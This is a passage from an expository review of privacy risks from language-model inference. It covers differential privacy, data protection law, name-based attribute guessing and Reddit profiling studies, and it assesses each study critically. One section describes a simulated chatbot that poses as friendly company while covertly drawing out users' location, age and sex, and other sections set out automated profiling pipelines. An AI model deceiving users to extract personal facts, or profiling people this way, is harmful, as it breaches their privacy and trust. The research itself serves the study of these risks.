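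Anna was never in the training data, so the comparison has to remove her notes from the context rather than remove training data. A researcher can do this with a control run, which repeats the task without the sensitive information to measure what a recipient would have guessed anyway. The control run gives 20%, so the rise to 95% comes from Anna's notes.

*Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, by Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer, proposes a similar test for anonymized data sets, called differential testing. A machine-learning algorithm predicts a person's sensitive attribute from the anonymized data. The tester then removes that person's record from the original data, anonymizes the rest again and repeats the prediction. If the two sets of predicted probabilities are similar, the prediction relied on other people's records. The result holds only for the algorithm and data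 tested, so it is weaker than a differential privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy always applies to a particular data set. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it in the announcement of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* as a way to quantify the risk to individuals when their information appears in a data set. Using differential privacy in training limits how much a model's weights depend on each training record. It does not limit how much an output depends on Anna's notes, which enter the model only when someone uses it.

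The argument about Mr S has the same gap. It begins when someone learns that he smokes, and Bun and colleagues don't discuss who told that person. If an assistant reveals his smoking from his private notes, it has broken his confidence, even though the link between smoking and cancer is public science.

The reader in Ohio is in a different position from the conference organizer. A control run without the commuter's comment would no longer point to Melbourne, so the inference depends on the commuter's data. But the reader already had the comment. A control run can show that an inference depends on a text, but whether the recipient already had that text must be checked separately.

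### Inference from other people's records

Some researchers hold that an inference can violate a person's privacy even if it doesn't depend on that person's own data. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang study "non-independent reasoning", which means learning about one record from others that share its underlying distribution. They argue that if Alice wants to keep her HIV status private, accurately inferring it breaches her privacy even if her record isn't in the data.

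Han and Wang's attack needs only the number of people who share the target's known characteristics and the number of those people who also have the sensitive attribute. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimate of the probability that the target has the attribute. Han and Wang call the result a disclosure if the noisy estimate is likely to be close to the true share of the matching group with the attribute, and that true share is well above the share in the whole data set.

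The village table meets both conditions easily. All 40 men over 60 had the lung disease, compared with 49 of all 200 men, which makes their rate about four times the overall rate. If the agency publishes both counts for the older men with a total ε of 1, the noise changes each count by about two on average. It might publish 42 men, of whom 39 are ill. A reader would still conclude that the 71-year-old neighbour is very probably ill. Without his record, the true counts would be 39 ill men out of 39, and the reader would reach the same conclusion.

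Han and Wang prove that the noisy estimate approaches the true share as the group grows, because the noise stays the same size while the counts increase. Adding enough noise to prevent the inference would also make the counts too inaccurate for researchers to use. They conclude that if such inferences violate privacy, differential privacy cannot provide both privacy and useful data. Bun and colleagues could accept this mathematics and still describe the result as science. The two sides disagree about whether the neighbour has grounds to object to an accurate statement about men like him.

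Han and Wang's attack doesn't require the people in the data to influence one another, but when they do, other people's records can reveal even more. Suppose an infection always strikes all five members of a household or none of them. A noisy count of cases with ε = 1 limits the effect of one person's record to a factor of 2.72. But the whole household changes the count by five, so the odds that a given member is ill can grow by a factor of exp(5), about 148, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 94%. If the agency leaves out that member's record, the other four still allow a factor of about 55, enough to raise 10% to 86%, so comparing results with and without one person's record misses most of the increase.

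In *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017) measure this effect with an inferential privacy parameter, the largest factor by which an observer, starting from any of a specified set of prior beliefs, might change their belief in a particular value of someone's data. If people's data are independent of one another, it equals the differential privacy parameter ε. It can be much larger if the observer is unsure about a general fact, such as how often smokers get cancer. Differential privacy still limits these changes in belief fairly well when correlations are weak, or when each person's data correlate strongly with only a few others'.

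As ε rises from zero, the inferential privacy parameter may grow slowly and then jump when ε reaches a critical value. Ghosh and Kleinberg derive this from the physics of magnets, where a small change in conditions can suddenly align a whole material. They say that protection from inferences based on other people's data is desirable in some cases but not all, and they don't treat every such inference as a violation.

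*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that organizations should have to justify certain high-risk inferences before using them. An organization would explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge the result. This would help Mr S if an insurer raised his premium, even though the insurer's knowledge about smoking did not come from his data. It would help Anna less, because the conference organizer may never make a formal decision about her.

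### Whether agencies should try to prevent inference

Some practical guidance leaves out inferential disclosure. The Centre for Humanitarian Data states that disclosure control techniques are not meant to prevent it. *Measuring Risk*, part of an online guide to disclosure control, gives two reasons for leaving it out. Agencies release microdata so that researchers can draw inferences from them, and inferences usually predict individual values poorly because they describe groups.

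The second reason depends on how accurate the predictions are. GPT-4 and similar models inferred many Reddit users' attributes correctly, so an agency can't assume that inferences about individuals are poor. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a model adds to simple guessing, and measuring that requires an imputation baseline.

Shlomo (2018), in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, calls inferential disclosure the main risk of concern and treats identity and attribute disclosure as parts of it. The main concern has changed because some agencies, which used to check each table before release, now let users build their own tables online. A user might request one table for a whole town and another for the same town without one street, then subtract them to get figures for the street. The result can reveal information about a person even when the counts in both tables are large.

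Shlomo's other example of inferential disclosure is a regression model that predicts an attribute very accurately, which can harm people who are not in the data set. Differential privacy limits what someone can learn by subtracting one table from another, because the difference depends on a few people's records, but it leaves an accurate regression model largely intact. An agency that adopts differential privacy to prevent inferential disclosure will therefore solve only part of the problem Shlomo describes.

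### Correct, confident, new and about an identified person

The definitions also differ on what a recipient has to learn. Suppose Anna's assistant tells her manager that Anna won't drink wine at the company dinner and needs several mornings off for appointments. The manager wrongly concludes that Anna is pregnant and passes her over for promotion. Dalenius's definition doesn't count this as a disclosure, because the manager's estimate has become less accurate.

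The statistician Diane Lambert took a different view in 1993. According to *Appendix to Disclosure Limitation in Longitudinal Linked Data* (Abowd and Woodcock, 2001), she saw disclosure as largely a matter of what an intruder believes, and warned that a false disclosure can harm someone as much as a true one, or more. She used "perceived identification" for cases where an intruder believes they have matched a record to a person, whether or not they have. ChatGPT's story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen shows how serious a false attribution can be. The story gave his home town and number of children correctly, which could make a reader more likely to believe the rest.

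The word "disclosure" is clearer if it covers only true facts and false attributions are recorded separately. An experiment that counts only correct guesses would miss the harm to Anna. A safeguard can also reduce one problem while making the other worse. In the drug survey, for example, a quarter of the people who took no drugs answer yes, and a careless reader may suspect all of them of taking drugs.

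High confidence is also a poor requirement for disclosure. Shlomo defines inferential disclosure as learning new attributes with a high degree of confidence, while Dalenius asks only for a more accurate estimate. The observer whose estimate rises from 2% to 20% still thinks Anna is probably healthy, but an insurer could charge her more because it sets prices by probability. A threshold such as Han and Wang's is useful for deciding which cases to act on, but it leaves out smaller changes that may matter to the person.

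Anna's lung doctor learns nothing new from a message that mentions her breathing exercises, but the doctor's new receptionist may learn a good deal. Confirming a rumour can also be a substantial disclosure, even when the recipient would say that they already knew. If a colleague is already 90% sure that Anna is ill and a message raises this to 99%, the odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1. That is a factor of 11, almost as much evidence as it takes to move someone from 2% to 20%.

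Under the wider definition of attribute disclosure, an inference can count as a disclosure even if the recipient doesn't know who the person is. In the Melbourne commuter example, the reader in Ohio learned a particular person's home city but not their name. Acs and colleagues similarly regard identification as only one way of learning about people, and warn against fixating on identity. They cite the opposing view of El Emam and Alvarez, who think agencies should guard against identification and let an ethics council judge harmful uses of inference.

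An inferred attribute can affect someone who remains anonymous. A forum moderator can ban an account without knowing its owner's name, and a harasser can send it messages. A name usually makes the consequences worse, since an employer can't act on an illness without knowing who has it.

### Inferred data in European and Californian law

European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so companies and agencies need to know when data count as anonymous. In April 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, published an opinion on this question. The Working Party told organizations to consider whether someone could single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer an attribute. The opinion defines inference as deducing "with significant probability" the value of one attribute from the values of others.

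Acs and colleagues object that a broad reading of this criterion would reject every useful data set, since people use data to discover how attributes are related. A narrower reading needs a limit on how specific and how accurate an inference may be, and choosing that limit is partly political. They would normally allow an inference based on a large population and reject one that depends on the records of one person or a small group. They admit that an inference about a group can still be harmful, so they want an ethics committee to review releases.

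The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This can include inferences, because the person need not have supplied the information. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish details about their partners. It ruled that publishing a partner's name can count as processing sensitive data if the name indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. In September 2025 the court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for every holder, because some holders may be unable to identify the person. By that reasoning, the commuter's home city could be personal data for the forum's operator but not for the reader in Ohio.

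California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see such inferences even if the business generated them internally. Since January 2025 the act has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. An assistant's stored list of its user's traits fits the clause on profiles fairly well. A single message from the assistant from which a conference organizer guesses Anna's illness fits it less well, because the assistant didn't write the message to create a profile.

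Unlike differential privacy, neither law makes protection depend on whether an inference used the person's own record. If a European insurer wrote in Mr S's file that he has a raised risk of cancer, the entry would normally be his personal data, even though the studies it relies on ended before he was born.

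## Facts guessed from a name alone

A model given only a person's name may recall facts about them, but it can also guess facts from the name itself. Maria Lindqvist, the invented employee whose e-mail address was easy to construct, is probably a woman who speaks Swedish. Her first name may also hint at her age, since first names go in and out of fashion. Models can make such guesses without being asked. Names enter chats through CVs and stored user details, and Pawar, Arora and colleagues, in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, found that models then make significant assumptions about a user's culture.

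A correct guess looks the same as a recalled fact. According to *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), a correct answer can come from a memorized record, cues in the context, a combination of indirect details from the training data, or the base rate.

### Scoring what a model associates with a name

In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested eight models on famous people and one of them on ordinary Europeans. They built on WikiMem, a collection of more than 5,000 test sentences that Staufer had compiled from Wikidata, a free online database of facts. The sentences cover 243 properties of people, including occupation, blood type and criminal convictions.

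WikiMem compares a true sentence, such as "Maria Lindqvist's native language is Swedish", with false ones that name other languages. It uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a sentence. The more the model expects a sentence, the lower its NLL. For a person h and a value v, the score is

score(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

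Here h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", h′ stands for names similar to h, and α sets the weight of the second part. The first part measures how much more likely the model is to produce the value after this name than after the generic subject. The second part subtracts the same measure for similar names.

Suppose a model gives "Swedish" a probability of 1% after "This person's native language is", 80% when the prompt uses Maria's name instead, and 76% when it uses any of several similar names. Counting only the last word, the first part of the score is ln(80% / 1%), or 4.38, and the average for similar names is ln(76% / 1%), or 4.33. With α = 1, the score is 4.38 − 4.33 = 0.05. The model strongly associates Maria with Swedish, but only slightly more than it does other people with Swedish names.

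WikiMem needs the probability of a complete sentence that the researcher supplies, which commercial chat services don't provide. Staufer and Morehouse therefore built LMP2, a browser-based tool that has the model complete a word instead. The user enters their name and the true answer. LMP2 sends the model a sentence that ends with the first two characters of the answer, such as "Maria Lindqvist's native language is sw", and 20 versions that end with two random letters instead. With five phrasings of the sentence, this makes 105 prompts per attribute. LMP2 instructs the model to output only the corrected last word.

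LMP2 then ranks the answers by

score(v) = 0.95 × c(v) / c_max + 0.05 × p(v)

where c(v) is the number of prompts that produced the answer v, c_max is the count for the most frequent answer, and p(v) is the average probability of v after subtracting the probability for a generic "Person". The tool also calculates a confidence between 0 and 1, which is high when one answer clearly dominates.

LMP2 subtracts only the generic baseline and, unlike WikiMem, does not adjust for similar names. In Maria's case, it would report a strong association with Swedish.

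### Famous people and invented people

The study covered 50 attributes, from eye colour to medical conditions. It included three small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five larger commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A). All of them are behind the leading models of late 2026.

For each attribute, Staufer and Morehouse selected 100 people with long, frequently visited Wikipedia pages. They also invented 100 people by combining first names and surnames from different countries, and used Google searches to remove names that resembled those of real people.

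For the famous people, the researchers scored each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of its answers that are correct) with recall (the share of the true answers it finds). Recall here is a statistical term unrelated to memory. A perfect F1 is 1. Grok-3 reached 0.54 and GPT-5 0.47, while Qwen3 scored 0.19 and Ministral 0.16. The larger models also reproduced sensitive facts about public figures, such as religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with a precision above 0.8.

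Some of this must be recall, and family names are better evidence of it than birth dates. Grok-3 had a precision of 0.71 on the names of famous people's mothers, while Ministral had 0.02 under the same marking rules. The paper also argues that a random guess at a full date of birth would be right less than once in 35,000 times, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5 had a precision of at least 0.83. However, its detailed results list a recall of zero for birth dates in all eight models, which is hard to reconcile with such high precision. The software also accepted answers whose text was similar enough to the truth, so wrong dates in the right format may have passed.

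Most models were less confident about the invented people, which the paper presents as support for its method. But confidence does not establish accuracy, since several models confidently gave "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness and "+1" as their phone number. The invented names also differed from ordinary ones because they paired a first name from one country with a surname from another. These conflicting cues about origin might make a model unsure even if it relied entirely on guessing. There are also no true answers for invented people, so their prompts presumably contained only random endings, while the prompts for famous people included the start of the correct answer.

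### The 303 European residents

Staufer and Morehouse then recruited 303 adults from 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each entered their full name, chose three of the 50 attributes and judged GPT-4o's answers. Its top answer was correct in 45% of cases. The table shows some of the attributes and how often participants had seen the information online or put it there.

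| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Top answer correct | Information online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

GPT-4o reached at least 60% on 11 attributes: the first four in the table, plus hair colour, facial hair, languages spoken, citizenship, place of education, awards received and number of people killed. The results for the last three come from very few participants. GPT-4o guessed awards correctly for two of three people. It guessed the number of people killed correctly for seven of eight, presumably because the answer was zero.

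Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, yet 72% of participants wanted models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. They had mostly avoided sensitive questions. In a separate survey of 155 people, phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions caused the most concern. Fewer than 3% of the tool's users tested their phone number or a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of those right.

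### Blue eyes and Swedish names

A model could achieve several of the 11 successes without knowing anything about the individual. Answering "male" for everyone would have been right for about 62% of the participants, and guessing from a list of men's and women's first names would do much better. Answering "heterosexual" for everyone would probably come close to 84%.

Staufer and Morehouse used eye colour as one test of whether GPT-4o was just guessing the most common answer. If it answered brown, the world's most common eye colour, for everyone, it would be wrong about every blue-eyed participant. Its accuracy was relatively high for blue-eyed people too, so the researchers conclude that naive guessing can hardly explain the results.

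The test rules out a single answer for everybody, but not a guess based on the name. As a hypothetical example, if 75% of people with Swedish names had blue eyes and 75% of people with Portuguese names had brown eyes, a stranger who knew only these two figures would answer "blue" for Maria Lindqvist and "brown" for João Pereira. The stranger would be right 75% of the time in both groups, and GPT-4o's 72% would be no better. A fair test needs real base rates by name or nationality, which the study does not give.

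The prompts may also have helped. Every random two-letter ending contained at least one vowel, so "bl" and "br" could appear in a prompt only if they came from a participant's own answer. They appeared in 5 of the 105 prompts, and the study doesn't show how much difference they made. Repeating the study with only the random endings would show this.

The authors call the eye-colour comparison exploratory and say they cannot fully rule out cues from names. They also say that subtracting a generic baseline can't separate training data about one person from patterns across many similar people. They argue that affected people and regulators care about what the model associates with a name, whatever the source. That is a reasonable view of the harm, especially for a false claim about a criminal conviction, but it leaves open whether GPT-4o's answers drew on any data about these participants.

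Other results from the study suggest that the model mostly guessed. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for the rest. Accuracy was also slightly lower for people with rare names than for people with common names, at 45.6% against 50.0%. If recall had been important, it should have been higher for rare names, since a rare name points to fewer people.

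The main evidence for recall is that GPT-4o correctly gave 60.8% of the attributes that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the others. But people are more likely to have put their sex online than their height, and sex is far easier to guess. A better comparison would look at one attribute at a time, such as occupation. Most participants who chose occupation said it was online, but GPT-4o got only two of the 30 right.

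### The imputation baseline

Survey statisticians have long used imputation, which means predicting a missing answer from the other answers. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether attacks on trained models reveal any more than this. In these attacks, the attacker knows most of a person's record and infers the rest using a model trained on the full record. The imputation baseline is a second attacker who has the same partial record and some other people's complete records, but no access to the model. The model's contribution is how much better the first attacker does than the second.

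Jayaraman and Evans used small neural networks, not language models. They trained one on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which operation a patient had, and another on 50,000 US census records to predict whether someone earned more than $90,000.

Earlier attacks were black-box, meaning they only send the model queries. One tries each possible value of the missing attribute and chooses the one that makes the model most confident in the patient's actual operation. About 28% of the Texas patients were Hispanic, so always answering "not Hispanic" was right 72% of the time, and imputation did equally well. Three of the attacks were right only 58% to 64% of the time. A fourth reached 74%, but it combined the model's answers with the imputed probabilities. On race in the census data, two attacks scored 6%, compared with 78% for always guessing the most common race.

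Average accuracy can hide serious cases, because the sensitive value is often rare. Jayaraman and Evans therefore also had each attacker choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000. Random choices would be right 28% of the time.

| Attacker | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and queries to the model | 60% | 42% | 33% |
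| Imputation and the model's internals | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker in the last row can see the activity of each neuron in the network. This attacker uses records of known ethnicity to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates most with being Hispanic, then checks how active they are for each target. This barely improved the success rate when the attacker had 5,000 other records, but doubled it when the attacker had only 50. In the census data, where the task was to find Asian respondents, it raised the success rate from 25% to 85% with 500 records.

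The networks apparently revealed general patterns rather than individual records. An average of 39 Hispanic patients were especially exposed, because imputation gave them a low probability of being Hispanic while the neurons gave them a high one. When Jayaraman and Evans removed these patients from the training data and retrained the network, about 23 were still exposed. Training with differential privacy (ε = 1) did not reliably reduce the attack's success either.

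Something similar is probably true when GPT-4o guesses a person's eye colour from their name. A reader may learn a lot from the guess even if GPT-4o has no information about that particular person, but will learn little if they already have good statistics on eye colour by surname.

### When 80% accuracy is no gain

Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 names and it gets both eye colour and occupation right for 80% of the people. They calculate two baselines, one using the most common answer for everyone and one using the most common answer among people with similar names.

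| Attribute | Most common answer | Best guess from the name | Model | Gain over the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye colour | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Occupation | 8% | 10% | 80% | 70 points |

The model guesses eye colour no better than is possible from names alone. Researchers who compared it only with always guessing the most common answer would wrongly credit it with a gain of 30 points. Names reveal almost nothing about occupation, so about 700 of the 800 correct answers must have another explanation, most likely recall.

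A gain of zero doesn't quite prove that the model contains no information about individuals. The name-based guess is wrong about the 200 people whose eye colour is unusual for their name. If the model were right about 100 of them but wrong about 100 people whom the name-based guess gets right, its accuracy would still be 80%. Brown-eyed Lindqvists would be a better test than blue-eyed Europeans in general, because a guess from the name gets their eye colour wrong.

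### Separating recall from guessing for an ordinary person

Suppose Maria is a dentist and a model associates her name with dentistry. Researchers could repeat the question with 99 other names and compare the strength of the association. If the model has no information about Maria herself, her name has about a 1% chance of ranking first. In a study of 300 participants, about three would rank first by chance, so one such result is only weak evidence.

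The control names should suggest the same sex, country and generation as the real name, but should not match anyone on the web. "Karin Lindqvist" would work if no such person existed. The study of American voters used a similar control when it shuffled first names and surnames within racial categories. The prompts should also leave out any part of the true answer.

Common names are harder to test, because the model may have read about several people called Maria Lindqvist. A researcher can add a detail, such as her town, to specify which one. But Staufer and colleagues warn that extra context can push a model towards stereotypes. The comparison names would need the same detail, so that any stereotype about the town affects all of them equally.

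Since retraining a large model without the documents about Maria would cost far too much, researchers could fine-tune a small open model on biographies of invented people and leave some of the biographies out. If the model then gives the correct native language as often for the omitted people as for the included ones, it is probably guessing from the name. If it gives the correct occupation only for the included people, it has recalled the occupation from training. The results may not hold for a much larger model whose training data contained a name only once or twice among billions of web pages.

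## Facts inferred from what a person wrote

A person's writing usually contains far more evidence about them than their name does. Maria Lindqvist's name suggests that she speaks Swedish, but a post in which she complains about patients who never floss would also suggest that she is a dentist.

### Cues and how they combine

Staab and colleagues published invented comments closely modelled on real ones they had collected from Reddit. One commuter saves money with a "faresaver" ticket near Stanley Park, which points to Vancouver. Another writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade, so must have been born around 1963. A third complains in unmistakably Singaporean English about seats in hawker centres. A student in Switzerland had to do "RS" before university, which suggests the student is a man, because RS is the Swiss army's basic training and only men have to do it.

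Most cues are weaker than these, but several weak ones can add up. The likelihood ratio measures a cue's strength by dividing how common the cue is among people with an attribute by how common it is among everyone else. As an example with invented percentages, suppose 2% of the writers on a large English-language forum live in Scotland, and one unknown writer leaves three cues over a few months.

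| Cue | Writers in Scotland | Other writers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses "wee" to mean small | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Mentions not paying for prescriptions | 8% | 1% | 8 |
| Has a public holiday on 2 January | 5% | 0.5% | 10 |

The odds that this writer lives in Scotland start at 1 to 49. By Bayes' rule, a reader can multiply them by each ratio in turn:

1/49 × 5 × 8 × 10 = 400/49

That is about 8.2 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The strongest cue, the January holiday, would alone have raised the probability to only 17%.

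Multiplying the ratios assumes that the cues are independent, both among Scots and among everyone else, but these three aren't. People in Northern Ireland also say "wee", and their prescriptions are free too. Once the reader has seen "wee", the remark about prescriptions is therefore weaker evidence that the writer is Scottish. If its ratio falls from 8 to 2, the final probability is 67%, so a reader who overlooks such overlaps will be too confident.

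A language model normally gives its guess without writing out any such calculation, but it seems to have learned many of the frequencies involved. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census answers, such as income, area and occupation, from each of 1,000 New York residents born outside the United States, and had it guess another of the person's answers. For all five attributes they tried, GPT-4 did better than always guessing the most common answer. For place of birth, income and sex, it nearly matched a conventional statistical model trained on about 100,000 census records.

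### The Reddit experiment

For their main experiment, Staab and colleagues took 520 random public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments themselves and recorded whatever they could infer about eight attributes, rating each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. They kept the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3.

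They then gave nine models the comments and dates, without the names of the forums. The prompt presented the task as a guessing game for an expert investigator and asked for step-by-step reasoning and three guesses per attribute. An exact age counted as correct if it was within five years. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% right on the first guess, and the largest got 66%.

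Labelling took the two annotators 112 hours, while GPT-4 finished in 27.5 minutes for about $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost more than a hundred times as much. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-4's advantage, because the annotators also had to rate every label.

The team checked for memorization by running a prefix test on the 720 comments that were at least 100 tokens long, and found only a few widely copied items. They could not run the test on Anthropic's models. The test also would not show whether a model recognized an author by style, as Claude did with Kelsey Piper, but such recognition is unlikely to explain success with hundreds of random pseudonymous accounts.

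### What the 85.5% leaves out

The annotators were fairly sure of only 26% of the 4,160 possible labels (eight attributes for each of 520 people). For each attribute, the table gives the number of profiles with a label, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Attribute | Profiles with a label | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 (54%) | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 (45%) | 86.2% |
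| Relationship status | 165 (32%) | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 (23%) | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 (22%) | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 (14%) | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 (8%) | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 (8%) | 62.5% |

GPT-4 was right about roughly 912 of the 4,160 labels, or 22%. The 85.5% accuracy applies only to attributes that a person had already managed to infer, so the chance of correctly profiling a random Reddit user is probably much lower. The comments also came only from 381 forums that were likely to reveal something, such as those for particular cities or for divorced men.

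A missing label doesn't prove that an attribute was safe from inference. The annotators needed the forum's name to infer 51 of the labels, and GPT-4 got many of those right from the text alone. It may also have guessed some unlabelled attributes correctly, but there were no labels to check those guesses against. Someone who uses GPT-4 on a stranger also has trouble telling which guesses are right, because the model will usually offer one even when the comments contain little evidence.

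Some labels required hardly any inference. The annotators gave 303 the lowest difficulty rating, and at that level a comment may simply state the attribute, for example by mentioning a master's degree. For location, age, occupation, place of birth and income combined, GPT-4 was right 85% of the time at the lowest difficulty and 69% at the highest, though only 13 labels had the highest rating.

The labels are also human guesses, since the team never asked the Reddit users. Two annotators who labelled the same profiles agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, and GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222. Some of its apparent errors may therefore have been the annotators' mistakes. A wrong answer can also count as correct, for example if an annotator and GPT-4 both assume that a woman who writes about engines is a man.

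The paper gives no base rates for the Reddit profiles. This matters most for attributes with few possible values, where always guessing the most common value can often be right. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a test of what models can infer from the ads people see, always answering "employed full-time" was right 56.7% of the time.

Staab and colleagues did run a test with a known base rate for sex. They used 100 tweets from each of 1,900 authors, about half of them women, from a 2018 research competition. GPT-4 correctly inferred the sex of 90.2% of the authors. The competition's best system, trained for the task, scored 82.2% on a different sample. GPT-4's result here is stronger evidence than its 97.8% on Reddit, because a model that always answered "male" would be right only about half the time. The paper has no similar test for inferring the other seven attributes from text.

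### A chatbot that looks for cues

An attacker who controls a chatbot can also ask questions that encourage people to reveal clues about themselves. Staab and colleagues considered it unethical to try this on real people, so they had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and its users. The chatbot was openly meant to be good company while secretly trying to find out where the user lived and their age and sex. In each turn, it privately noted what it had learned, told an invented story about itself and asked a related question, for example about local traffic or a favourite beer.

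The simulated users were told not to reveal these three facts. In 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's first guess was right 60% of the time for location, 68% for sex and 50% for age. The result for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The simulated users were also told to give specific answers that strongly reflected their profiles, so they may have left more cues than a guarded person would. Most real users, however, would have no reason to be guarded with a friendly chatbot.

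### SynthPAI

Staab and colleagues didn't publish the Reddit profiles they used, so other researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on the same data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) argues that the lack of public data has held back research on the subject.

Mireshghallah and Li classified only 5.8% of the privacy papers in their 2025 survey as work on indirect inference, compared with 48.4% on leaks of training data. Even that 5.8% includes research on working out where a photograph was taken and older work on the numerical representations that models make of text. They attribute the imbalance mainly to the large research communities that had formed around techniques such as differential privacy. Their survey covered eight conferences on machine learning, language processing and security, so it missed work published elsewhere,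 such as at conferences on human-computer interaction.

Yukhymenko and colleagues built a substitute called SynthPAI, in which every person is invented:

1. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles with the same eight attributes as the Reddit experiment, and gave each one a writing style.
2. Language-model agents played these people in simulated forum threads. Their instructions were to let the profile show strongly in their comments without stating the attributes.
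3. GPT-4 marked which attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and a person checked and corrected the marks. The team kept a label only if it matched the profile.

The result is 7,823 comments in 103 threads, with 1,110 labels. Unlike the Reddit labels, these are true by construction. They cover 46% of the 2,400 possible attributes, a larger share than the 26% on Reddit, presumably because the agents had instructions to leave cues.

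The team repeated the Reddit experiment on SynthPAI with 18 models. GPT-4 again did best, with 76%, and the models tested in both experiments ranked in the same order. Scores were about ten points lower than on Reddit. Yukhymenko and colleagues think one main reason is that real people sometimes state their age, location and income in a single post, and the agents avoided doing this.

In a test of whether SynthPAI's synthetic comments were realistic, 40 people read a mixture of synthetic and real comments and identified the source correctly 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. But they judged one comment at a time, and half of SynthPAI's comments are no longer than 69 characters, so the test doesn't show whether a whole profile resembles a real person's comment history.

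*AccretionLink* (2026) warns that regularities left by the generating model limit how far results from SynthPAI apply to human writing. An agent playing a Scottish nurse will tend to write what a language model associates with Scottish nurses, which another language model may easily recognize, whereas real nurses' writing fits those associations less closely. Researchers have still used SynthPAI widely, partly because they lack an alternative. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes it as the only public dataset for the task, and points out that collections of real chatbot conversations don't include the facts about their writers needed to check a guess.

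### Newer models and the same benchmark

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on SynthPAI, using the prompt from the Reddit experiment. They also tested their own system, AutoProfiler, in which one agent plans, one collects comments in batches of ten, one extracts personal details and one resolves contradictions.

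| Attribute | GPT-4, one prompt | GPT-5, one prompt | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

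With a single prompt, GPT-5 scored only 0.4 to 4.5 points higher than GPT-4 on SynthPAI. The benchmark had been public for about a year when GPT-5 came out, so it may have been in GPT-5's training data, which would make the real improvement smaller. Accuracy with a simple prompt had more or less stopped rising. Accuracy for sex had little room to improve, and the comments may often contain too little evidence of age or income for even a better model to settle on one answer.

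AutoProfiler's larger gains suggest that a single prompt overlooks some cues, but they depend on how the researchers set up and graded the test. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two methods using GPT-4o on 700 of the labels, and accepted the right region instead of the exact place. The single prompt scored 88.7% and AutoProfiler 88.3%.

### Longer and real histories

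SynthPAI's invented people wrote about 26 comments each, far fewer than an active forum user writes. Khan and colleagues also ran tests on 208 real Reddit users, with an average of 450 comments each, after removing comments that directly disclosed the facts to be inferred. With a single prompt, GPT-4o got age and sex right 92.1% of the time. The true answers came from tags that users attached to their own names, so the sample contains only people willing to display such facts.

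Du and colleagues used AutoProfiler to search for any personal detail in the histories of 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. It listed about 86 attributes per person, including some that the user had stated. One user's worry about fitting into a Mazda Miata, a small sports car, hinted at his height. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the attributes and accepted nearly all of them. Since they didn't know who the users were, they could judge only whether the comments supported each attribute, not whether it was true.

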